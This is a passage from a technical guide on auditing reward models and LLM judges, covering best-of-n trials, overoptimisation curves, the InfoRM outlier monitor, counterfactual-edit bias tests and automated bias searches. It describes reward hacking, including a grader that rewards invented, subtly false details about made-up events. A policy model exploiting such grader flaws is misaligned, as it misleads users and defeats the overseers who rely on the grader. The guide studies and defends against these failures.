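These correlations call for caution because they appear to rest on seven graders, six of them versions of Qwen3. With seven points, a measured correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, which is too wide to show that accuracy is a poor predictor in general. The results also include a small exception, in which training Qwen3-14B on labels alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 with the original grader. Rewarding the grader only if both verdict and rationale were right raised fidelity to 54.0% and the policy's average to 61.7.

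The check may also favour models that resemble Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference rationales and marked the graders against them. Gemini's own verdicts failed only 1.7% of the time, as expected. But GPT-5 in its reasoning mode failed only 3.4% of the time, so the check does not simply reward resemblance to Gemini. Human annotators who repeated the check on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts mostly agreed with Gemini (F1 of 0.90). A written rationale may still differ from what produced the verdict. Ordinary reward models return only a number, so an auditor has to infer what drives the score from how it responds to edits.

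The two papers' findings conflict less than their headline correlations suggest. The correlation of 0.87 is for best-of-16 selection, which Lai and colleagues did not test. It was also measured across 113 reward models ranging from very poor to very good, whereas Lai and colleagues compared graders within a few points of each other. Correlations shrink when the range is narrow. For reinforcement learning, both papers found that accuracy does little to predict which of several decent graders will train the best policy.

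The two papers do differ on how badly a decent grader can fail. None of the nine well-matched reward models in Malik and colleagues' runs caused a collapse. This may be partly because they report the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still count as improved. Lineage may also matter, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and RRM-32B does not, but it cannot explain the 2.3-point gap between the two retrained versions of Qwen3-14B. Neither paper separates these explanations.

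A benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting poor graders but a weak basis for choosing among good ones. It is even weaker evidence that a repair worked, since Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on an audit distribution can certify that a bias has been removed.

### Running a trial

Best-of-n is the easier trial because it requires no training. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Take several hundred prompts from the intended use that played no part in training the grader.
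2. Sample a large pool of answers to each prompt from the starting model, say 256, and score them all with the grader.
3. For n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, pick the highest-scoring answer among n from the pool.
4. Judge the quality of the picked answers with an independent measure, hiding both n and the grader's score from whoever does the judging.
5. Plot the average score and the average quality as n rises.

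If the independent measure shares the grader's blind spot, both curves will rise together and the trial will look like a success. The measure can be a specialised metric, as well as a script, a qualified person or an LLM judge. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on hard pairs of translations. It picked the better translation 86% of the time from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time from Chinese into English, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann also notes that developers often use metrics to generate training data for reward models. A metric used this way is no longer independent of the reward model it helped to train.

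The usual horizontal axis is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the starting model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of n answers multiplies the probability of an answer at u by n × u^(n−1), because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. KL is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the picked answers, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

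For n = 16, the KL is ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. An LLM judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 produces many ties, so the true KL is below the formula's value.

Suppose the appliance company runs this trial on its support grader with 400 prompts. The KL column and the chance of drawing a rare flaw are exact calculations, and the last two columns are invented.

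| n | KL (nats) | Chance that a one-in-1,000 flaw is among the n | Grader's average score | Answers that experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 70% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 74% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 2.3 | 73% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% | 2.8 | 66% |

The score keeps rising with n, but the acceptance rate peaks at around n = 16. With 400 prompts, each acceptance rate has a standard error of just over 2 points, so the dip from 74% to 73% is well within sampling error. The fall from 74% to 66% is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, which is reasonable evidence that heavy selection does harm. The auditor should next read the rejected answers at n = 256 and look for what they share.

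An auditor who had stopped at n = 16 would have seen only improvement. As the third column shows, a flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers is absent from 98% of groups of 16, so the grader can rarely select it. Finding rare flaws requires a large n, or a policy that training has already made more likely to produce them.

If the company intends to train a policy with the grader, it also needs a short reinforcement learning run, because best-of-n results may not carry over to training. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models gave the best results in best-of-16 selection but some of the worst in PPO. The auditor should use the planned policy, prompts and KL penalty, save checkpoints at regular intervals, and continue past the point where the developers mean to stop. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same held-out prompts, and the auditor records the grader's score, the independent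 measure and the KL. The KL has no simple formula here, so the auditor estimates it by averaging ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from the checkpoint.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which true quality falls as the grader's score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

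With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score R followed two different curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

In both, α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Their values depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, which is d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 150. At n = 16, the curve has reached 90% of its peak and is still rising.

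Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training.

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at that distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

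"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. KL is therefore a misleading axis for comparing the two methods, although it works for comparisons within one method. The grader's own score is a better horizontal axis for a chart of both methods, because it makes their curves look much more alike.

Part of the gap between score and quality needs no special flaw in the grader. Suppose that the score equals true quality plus random noise, that both follow normal distributions, and that they are independent. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected share of the gain that is real is

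variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the score is real improvement. Under these assumptions, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues observed falls, so there must have been another cause, such as features that the proxy rewarded and the gold model did not. Ordinary noise may explain why quality lags behind the score, but a fall in quality as the score rises suggests that the grader rewards something harmful and that the answers are worth an auditor's time to read.

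Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their curves well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

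Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the training data contain M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. Whatever method the developers use to learn from the comparisons, the gain in true reward within a KL budget K is at most

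σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about σ × √(2 ln m) above the average, so the data limit is about σ × √(2 ln(2pM)). Once K exceeds ln(2pM), further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the grader.

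If p is 0.001, the data limit is ln 201, or about 5.3 nats, with 100,000 comparisons and about 7.6 nats with a million. Ten times the data thus justifies 2.3 more nats of optimisation and raises the highest possible gain by about 20%. Since nobody can measure p directly, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget already found in a trial than for setting one from scratch.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score, with noisy and noiseless labels and with two methods of optimisation. However, both this study and the 2022 experiments used a gold model's score as the measure of quality, so a failure that the gold model also rewards would look like improvement. The curves can therefore guide how far to optimise,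 but they cannot rule out blind spots that the proxy and gold models share.

### Noticing overoptimisation during training

Independent judgements at every checkpoint are expensive, so a cheaper warning signal would help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) derives one from a modified reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM has an information bottleneck between the language model and the final score, which is a compressed and slightly noisy numerical summary of the prompt and answer. The summary is trained to predict which answer people preferred, with a penalty for carrying other information. This is meant to remove features irrelevant to the preference, such as length.

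Miao and colleagues noticed that reward-hacked answers lay far from the starting model's answers in the space of these summaries, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close. They turned this into an indicator, the *Mahalanobis outlier probability* (MOP), in four steps:

1. Run answers from the starting model and from the current policy through InfoRM and collect their summaries.
2. Compute how far each of the policy's summaries lies from the average for the starting model. Mahalanobis distance divides by the usual spread in each direction, so a small shift in a direction that hardly ever varies counts for more than a large shift in one that varies a lot.
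3. Convert the squared distance to a p-value with the chi-squared distribution, on the assumption that the starting model's summaries are roughly normal.
4. Report the share of the policy's answers with a p-value below 0.01.

If the policy had not moved and the assumption held exactly, MOP would be about 1%. In training runs with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The same runs deteriorated in their later stages, judging by GPT-4's comparisons of the policy with the starting model. Miao and colleagues suggest using the rise in MOP to decide when to stop training. They found the pattern of outliers with four language models and fifteen datasets.

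InfoRM also trained better policies than a standard reward model. With Llama 2 7B on prompts about harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained policy's answers 63.6% of the time and the other policy's 7.6% of the time, with ties making up the rest. InfoRM's advantage was less secure against a standard reward model combined with a KL penalty. With Qwen2.5 7B on the same prompts, InfoRM on its own won 29.7% of those comparisons and lost 37.8%. The two Llama 2 reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in the training data. On helpfulness, the standard one scored 73.6% and InfoRM 73.7%. On four public benchmarks with less familiar material, InfoRM was more accurate by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points. On RewardBench, for example, it scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%.

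A team can use InfoRM purely as a monitor while training the policy with a different reward model. Miao and colleagues measured MOP for their standard runs this way. The team still has to build InfoRM, because the outliers in a standard reward model's internal representations were scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacking.

The evidence that outliers are hacked answers comes from GPT-4, which labelled answers using a list of known symptoms, including excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Miao and colleagues had no gold score to check these labels against. GPT-4 would have labelled any kind of hacking missing from the list as normal, and a real improvement unlike anything the starting model wrote could also raise MOP. A sudden rise in MOP is therefore a reason to have people read the flagged answers before deciding whether to stop training.

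The indicator is also less informative once it becomes part of the training objective. Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the same Mahalanobis distance from the reward. MOP stayed low in those runs, but training had penalised what MOP measures. The better evidence is that GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to those trained with InfoRM alone, by 39.2% to 16.3% with Llama 2 on the harmlessness prompts and by 28.2% to 24.2% on the helpfulness prompts.

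## Testing for a suspected bias with controlled edits

When auditors read answers that a grader scores too highly, they often notice a shared feature, such as an apology or a bulleted list. The grader may be rewarding that feature, or the feature may just be common in answers that are good for other reasons. To find out which, auditors edit the feature in real answers and check how the scores change.

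### Measuring the effect of one attribute

Suppose the appliance company's auditor suspects that the support grader rewards answers for opening with an apology. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without apologies would not settle the question, because answers that apologise may also be longer or more careful. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that such a comparison can show a large effect for an attribute that the reward model ignores.

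The auditor should instead make *counterfactual pairs*, meaning two answers to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the intended use, with one real answer to each.
2. Add an apology to each answer that lacks one, remove it from each answer that has one, and change nothing else.
3. Score both versions with the grader.
4. Average the differences. With A for the attribute,

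R(A) = mean of [r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A)]

5. Show the same pairs to the reference judge, in random order and without the scores.

It is worth reporting the added and removed apologies separately as well, because Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially.

The fifth step is necessary because R(A) measures what the grader rewards, and rewarding A is a fault only if A does not improve the answer. For example, an apology may well improve a reply to a customer whose toaster caught fire.

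Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) show in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* how much comparing a grader's preferences with people's can change the result. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with about 100 pairs for each. Four reward models and three LLM judges assessed the pairs, and three people chose the better answer in each. The models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. An auditor who looked only at the models' preferences might have taken the preference for lists as a severe bias and corrected it first, even though people shared it.

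The reward models chose the flattering version roughly as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on about 40% of individual pairs. The auditor should therefore compare verdicts pair by pair, because similar overall rates can hide such differences.

### The significance test

Suppose the 200 apology pairs have a mean difference of 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The test then takes three steps:

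standard error = 2.0 / √200 ≈ 0.14
t = 0.4 / 0.14 ≈ 2.8
two-sided p ≈ 0.005

If apologies had no average effect, about 5 samples in 1,000 would show a difference at least this far from zero in either direction. For a single planned test, this would be strong evidence of an effect.

If the auditor tested 20 attributes, however, the Bonferroni correction raises p to about 0.10 (20 × 0.005), so the result is no longer statistically significant. It doesn't show that the grader is unbiased either, since the uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. A sensible next step is to test only apologies on 200 new pairs, which needs no correction for the other 19 attributes. If the true effect is 0.4, this second test has about an 80% chance of detecting it. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the auditor chose to retest apologies after seeing a high first result.

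An effect of 0.4 would be worth finding because, if it applied equally to every answer, training with β = 0.25 would multiply the odds of an apology by e^(0.4/0.25), or about 5.

### Reward Auditor

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied paired edits to 26 models: 21 ordinary reward models, three general language models acting as judges, and two policies trained directly on comparisons. Each policy's implied score for an answer depends on how much more probable the policy makes that answer than a reference model does.

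The audit used items from RM-Bench with a known better answer. For each item, it computed the model's confidence in that answer, sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)), before and after an edit that should not change which answer is better. The effect size is the mean drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. (The same division gives 0.2 for the apology example.)

Zang and colleagues found that the drops were often far from normally distributed, so they used a *permutation test*. If an edit has no systematic effect, each drop is as likely to be negative as positive. The test randomly flips the signs of the drops B times, recalculates t each time, and counts how many of these values are at least as large as the original t. If that count is c, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if B = 9,999 and c = 49, the p-value is 0.005.

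To correct for testing ten edits, they adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The basic version sorts the p-values from L tests, compares the kth smallest with k × 0.05/L, and keeps all findings up to the largest k that passes. This is more lenient than Bonferroni. The apology result would remain significant if it had the third-smallest p-value of the 20, where the threshold is 0.0075. The adapted version also relaxes the threshold for groups of edits in which real effects seem common.

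The table shows the results on chat items. A model counts as failing if the paper marks its loss of confidence as significant at the 5% level.

| Edit | Models failing, of 26 | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks and other emphasis | 2 | 0.313 (GRM-llama3-8B-distill) |
| Prompt: extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | 0.247 (Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B) |
| Prompt: random username added | 12 | 0.509 (Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B) |
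| Prompt: random web link added | 13 | 0.530 (Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B) |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 | 0.391 (GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft) |
| Answer: longer version | 4 | 0.774 (SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct) |
| Answer: Markdown formatting | 9 | 0.906 (SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct) |
| Answer: synonyms | 20 | 0.449 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Answer: translation | 22 | 0.741 (Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B) |
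| Answer: translation, longer and in Markdown | 11 | 0.696 (SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct) |

Starling-RM-34B, tulu-2-dpo-13b and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B passed all ten tests. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did worst, passing only the emphasis and length tests. A model can pass with a larger effect than one that fails. One of the Gemma models passed the last test in the table with an effect of 0.192, while Qwen3-8B failed on synonyms with 0.109, probably because the correction set different thresholds for them.

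Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rewarded extra spaces between the words of an answer. The model passed the test with extra spaces in the prompt (0.143, not significant) but failed six others, including typing errors (0.271), synonyms (0.449) and translation (0.549). Passing a test with one edit is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass with another, even a similar one.

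The audit can also miss a bias that R(A) would detect. If a model adds 2 points for bold text and the edit puts bold text in both answers, the gap between their scores stays the same and so does the model's confidence. The test also detects only lost confidence. On safety prompts that a model should answer, emphasis raised internlm2-20b-reward's confidence in the better answer by about one standard deviation of the differences (an effect size of −1.003). This counts as a pass, although a model that reacts so strongly to punctuation is not very robust. An auditor looking for bias in either direction should use a two-sided test.

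Zang and colleagues tested whether their risk measure predicts training results. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and used each to train one Llama 3 8B policy normally and another with perturbed prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the less often its perturbed policy won (rank correlation −0.88). The change in the reward model's accuracy under the same edits predicted this much less well (−0.26). However, ten models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

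### Social groups, dialect and formatting

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman.", to the start of answers. Their first test compared two answers that differed only in this prefix, so an unbiased model should choose the answer with each identity half the time.

One Llama 2 7B reward model was trained on legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes as preference labels. It scored the answer with the "woman" prefix higher than the same answer without a prefix in 98.8% of cases, and higher than the answer with the "man" prefix in about 90%. The second comparison is better evidence of gender bias because both answers have a prefix. In the first, the higher score could also be due to the presence of an odd opening sentence.

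A second test put prefixes on answers of different quality. Without prefixes, the model picked the better answer 79% of the time.

| Where "I am a woman." appears | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worse answer only | −18.0 |
| Better answer only | +9.0 |
| Both answers | −0.1 |

An ordinary benchmark could miss this bias because, as the last row shows, when both answers have the prefix, its effect cancels out and accuracy hardly changes. On Reddit questions about human resources, adding "man" to the better answer and "woman" to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%, below chance. *reWordBench* (2025) also reports below-chance accuracy for some reward models after edits that should not have changed the ranking.

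The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit data gave higher scores with "woman" in the prefix than with "man", and the lowest scores with no prefix. Models trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers gave the highest scores with no prefix. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training but similar ones after training on the Reddit data, which suggests that the bias comes mainly from that data. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the models are older and the prefixes are artificial, so the numbers measure how sensitive a reward model can be to such cues, not how often real answers would trigger the bias.

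*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tests reward models for dialect bias using paired texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language. Average agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on the African American Language texts, and the models often gave those texts lower scores.

Formatting bias is difficult to test for because people like some formatting too. In one dataset of 700,000 comparisons, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that preferred answers were about 19% longer on average than rejected ones. Both GPT-4 and human labellers favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks. A reward model can exaggerate such a slight preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time. But in the edited pairs, reward models trained on that data preferred jargon far more often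 than people did.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual text intractable to generate and uses language models to approximate it. Any real edit is likely to change something besides the intended attribute, which can create a bias in the results or hide one.

An apology adds words, so a grader that gives longer answers higher scores will appear to reward apologies. The auditor can check for this with a control edit, such as replacing the apology with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the apology raises the score by 0.4 and the neutral sentence raises it by 0.3, most of the increase is not due to apologising.

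An edit can also damage the answer. In one *Reward Auditor* example, about a month that begins on a Monday, the original answer correctly gives the 23rd as a Tuesday, but the "longer version" concludes that it is a Wednesday. A lower score for the longer version is therefore correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a wordier answer replaces "stress" with a phrase about cortisol levels, which adds jargon as well as length. Before running the test, someone should read a random sample of pairs and discard or repair any edit that alters facts. The auditor should also compare the average length of the two versions.

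If a script can make the edit, it usually should. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting the double asterisks that mark it in Markdown. Deleting those asterisks gives two versions of the text with exactly the same words.

**Traces of the rewriting model.** Most attributes need a language model to make the edit, and it will often tidy up the text at the same time. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews, testing whether a reward model cares if a review starts with a vowel. They put typing errors into the reviews that did, and GPT-4o corrected the errors while changing the first word. One review went through these versions:

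| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typing errors? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because GPT-4o has corrected the errors in both. RATE, a method from Reber and colleagues, uses this second comparison for every pair. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

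Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption would fail if the rewriting model added a sympathetic paragraph with each apology but deleted only the word "sorry" when told to remove the apology. Reading both rewrites and repeating the test with a rewriting model from another company should expose many such cases.

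Rewriting answers twice can change the conclusions about real reward models. Using this method, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length across several leading models than a plain comparison of averages gave. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. This fits the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who also rewrote answers twice and found that the models preferred the longer version in only 60.1% of pairs.

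R(A) is an average, so it can be small even when the bias is large in one topic. Suppose that the 200 apology pairs cover five topics, with 40 pairs each. A mean difference of 0.4 could come from an effect of 0.4 in every topic, or from an effect of 2.0 on complaints and none elsewhere. In the second case, the standard deviation within each topic would be about 1.8, and a test on the 40 complaints alone would give a t of nearly 7. That result would easily remain significant after correction for 100 tests (20 attributes in each of five topics), although the overall result was not significant after correction for 20.

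Such differences between topics are common. The following table shows how many of the ten *Reward Auditor* tests some of the models failed in each area.

| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety prompts it should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
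| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An audit of URM-LLaMa-3-8B on only mathematics and code would have found nothing, but the model's effect sizes on safety prompts reached 1.548. *BiasReducer* (2026), which corrects reward models using edits to particular attributes, found that the most useful edits varied with the dataset and the reward model.

The auditor should choose the topics before looking at the scores, include enough pairs for each, and count every combination of topic and attribute as a test when correcting the p-values. If splitting the results by a topic the auditor had not planned to test reveals a striking effect, the auditor needs new pairs on that topic to confirm it.

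## Searching for failures nobody has listed

A controlled edit can only test an attribute that somebody already suspects. An automated search found that a reward model gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words, a bias few auditors would have thought to check for.

Auditors can search for a general bias they can describe in a sentence, such as "rewards unsupported quotations", or for individual answers that the grader misjudges. Once they have described a bias, they can test for it on any prompt, and developers know what to look for in their training data. Developers can add a misjudged answer to the training data straight away, but the answer alone doesn't show why the grader misjudged it.

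### Searching for a bias in words

Wang and colleagues built a search in which language models propose biases and controlled edits test them. An attribute A counts as a bias if it passes two tests. R(A), the average paired difference from the previous section, must be above zero, so the reward model likes the attribute. J(A), the share of pairs in which an LLM judge picks the version with the attribute, must be below 50%, counting a tie as half. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search handles one topic at a time:

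1. **Write the prompts.** The researchers wrote 20 short topic descriptions, such as requests for help debugging Python code. For each topic, one language model thought up scenarios and another wrote several prompts for each scenario.
2. **Sample and score answers.** Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. **Propose attributes.** A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and lists features that separate the high scores from the low ones. The researchers reverse the scores first, so that the reward model's favourites look like the bad answers. This steers the proposals towards undesirable features. The instructions don't mention reward models, because the language model might then just list biases it had read about. After merging duplicates, 64 candidates remain.
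4. **Test them on edited pairs.** GPT-5 mini edits each attribute into answers to 16 prompts (32 in later rounds), and the reward model and the judge each compare the versions with and without it.
5. **Select.** The search drops some of the candidates that the reward model likes least or the judge likes most, then keeps the 16 with the best combinations of the two results.
6. **Mutate and repeat.** A language model sees how each survivor has done so far and writes four variations of it, which go back to step 4. Over five rounds, the search tests 320 attributes per topic.
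7. **Validate.** The last ten candidates face new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). Both tests must remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers then remove duplicates by hand, along with anything that people would not find undesirable.

The search covers one topic at a time because a bias can exist in one topic and not in others. On 512 varied prompts, the reward model preferred only bold text out of seven kinds of formatting. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly preferred lists.

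### What the search found

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B). It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The candidates included claiming to learn continuously from conversations, claiming to have run a web search, and telling believers in a conspiracy theory to keep gathering evidence.

The researchers then tested all 17 candidates on prompts that the search had never used. They required evidence from at least two of the three rewriting models, in case one had made a mistake. To do this, they doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values. They doubled it because, if at most one rewriter shows a real effect, at least two of the p-values are due to chance. The second-smallest can then fall below some value t only if at least one of those two does, which has a probability of at most 2t. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and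 0.4 give 0.0004, or 0.0068 after multiplying by 17 for the number of candidates. That passes the threshold of 0.01 even though the third p-value is not significant. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

The triple-space bias came from the topic of political opinions, and its history shows why the search runs for several rounds:

| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge prefers it |
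|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The discovery of the triple-space bias began by chance, when one sampled answer contained a typing error. The reward model disliked the first two attributes, so a search that dropped every candidate with a negative effect would have stopped there. Instead, the selection step removes only a limited share of candidates in each round. It then favours those that no other candidate beats on both measures, which are how much the reward model likes an attribute and how much the judge dislikes it. Extra spacing and triple spaces could both be kept, since the reward model liked the first more and the judge disliked the second more. When the researchers tested triple spaces on all 20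 topics, the bias appeared for most, but not all, conversational prompts that called for plain text.

A second reported finding was that the reward model gave higher scores to short, unsourced quotations from a named official when the question was about a plausible but made-up event. In one pair, the original answer says that it cannot provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the edited version adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe". The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they wrote their own attribute: giving specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. Such details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points (± 0.51), but the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. If that increase applied to every answer, training with β = 1 would multiply the odds of invented details by about 12.

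A person therefore found the larger result by following up a lead. The search's description was accurate but too narrow, and a developer who trained the reward model only to reject unsourced quotations might have left most of the problem unfixed.

### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues planted biases to measure how often the first step overlooks one. They chose three attributes that a script can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They used one reward model to produce both the reward scores and the judge's scores. For answers with the chosen attribute, they added a fixed bonus to the reward score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores.

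The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It succeeded most often when many sampled answers had the attribute and many did not, and much less often when the attribute was very rare or nearly universal.

These results are rough because each rate comes from only ten trials. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 72%. The test also covers only the proposals, not the later rounds. Since the success rate hardly changed with the strength of the signal, the language model may have been listing familiar features of chatbot answers rather than analyzing the scores closely. If so, it would do worse on a bias as odd as triple spacing.

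It is hard to propose an attribute that doesn't appear in the samples, and rare flaws often won't appear. Mutation can sometimes find such an attribute, as it did with triple spaces, which none of the sampled answers contained, but it needs a related attribute to start from. An auditor can improve the odds of finding rare flaws by adding answers from a trial optimisation to the samples. The appliance company's auditor could also start the search with a few attributes taken from complaints about the chatbot.

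The search defines a bias as a disagreement between the reward model and the judge, so it also cannot find a bias that they share. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they found are plainly undesirable to people too. That is a good reason to trust the findings, but it is not evidence about what the search missed.

The edits could also be better controlled. To save money, the researchers compared each original answer with one rewrite, instead of comparing two rewrites as Reber and colleagues recommend. Using three rewriting models makes up for this only if they leave different traces in the text. Some originals already had the attribute (33% in the worst case), which makes the measured effect too small.

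The evidence so far covers only one family of reward models, a limit that Wang and colleagues attribute to the cost of the judge. A natural next step would be to test the set that Fein and colleagues used, which includes three Skywork models with the same training procedure but different base models. A bias in all three would suggest that the training data, rather than the base model, is the source. Wang and colleagues also used synthetic prompts because they had trouble extracting coherent topics from public chat logs, and real users may ask different things. They compared searches with five rounds, three rounds and one large round, each testing 320 attributes per topic. The five-round search found the most biases and the most varied ones, but they ran each version only once, so the ranking could be due to chance.

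### BiasScope: the same idea for LLM judges

An LLM judge can explain its verdicts, and those explanations can help reveal biases nobody has listed. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven known biases and a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites each worse answer to add one of these biases. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices. Where it picks the worse answer, the researchers ask it to elaborate on its faulty reasoning, and the teacher reads the result and names any new bias it finds.

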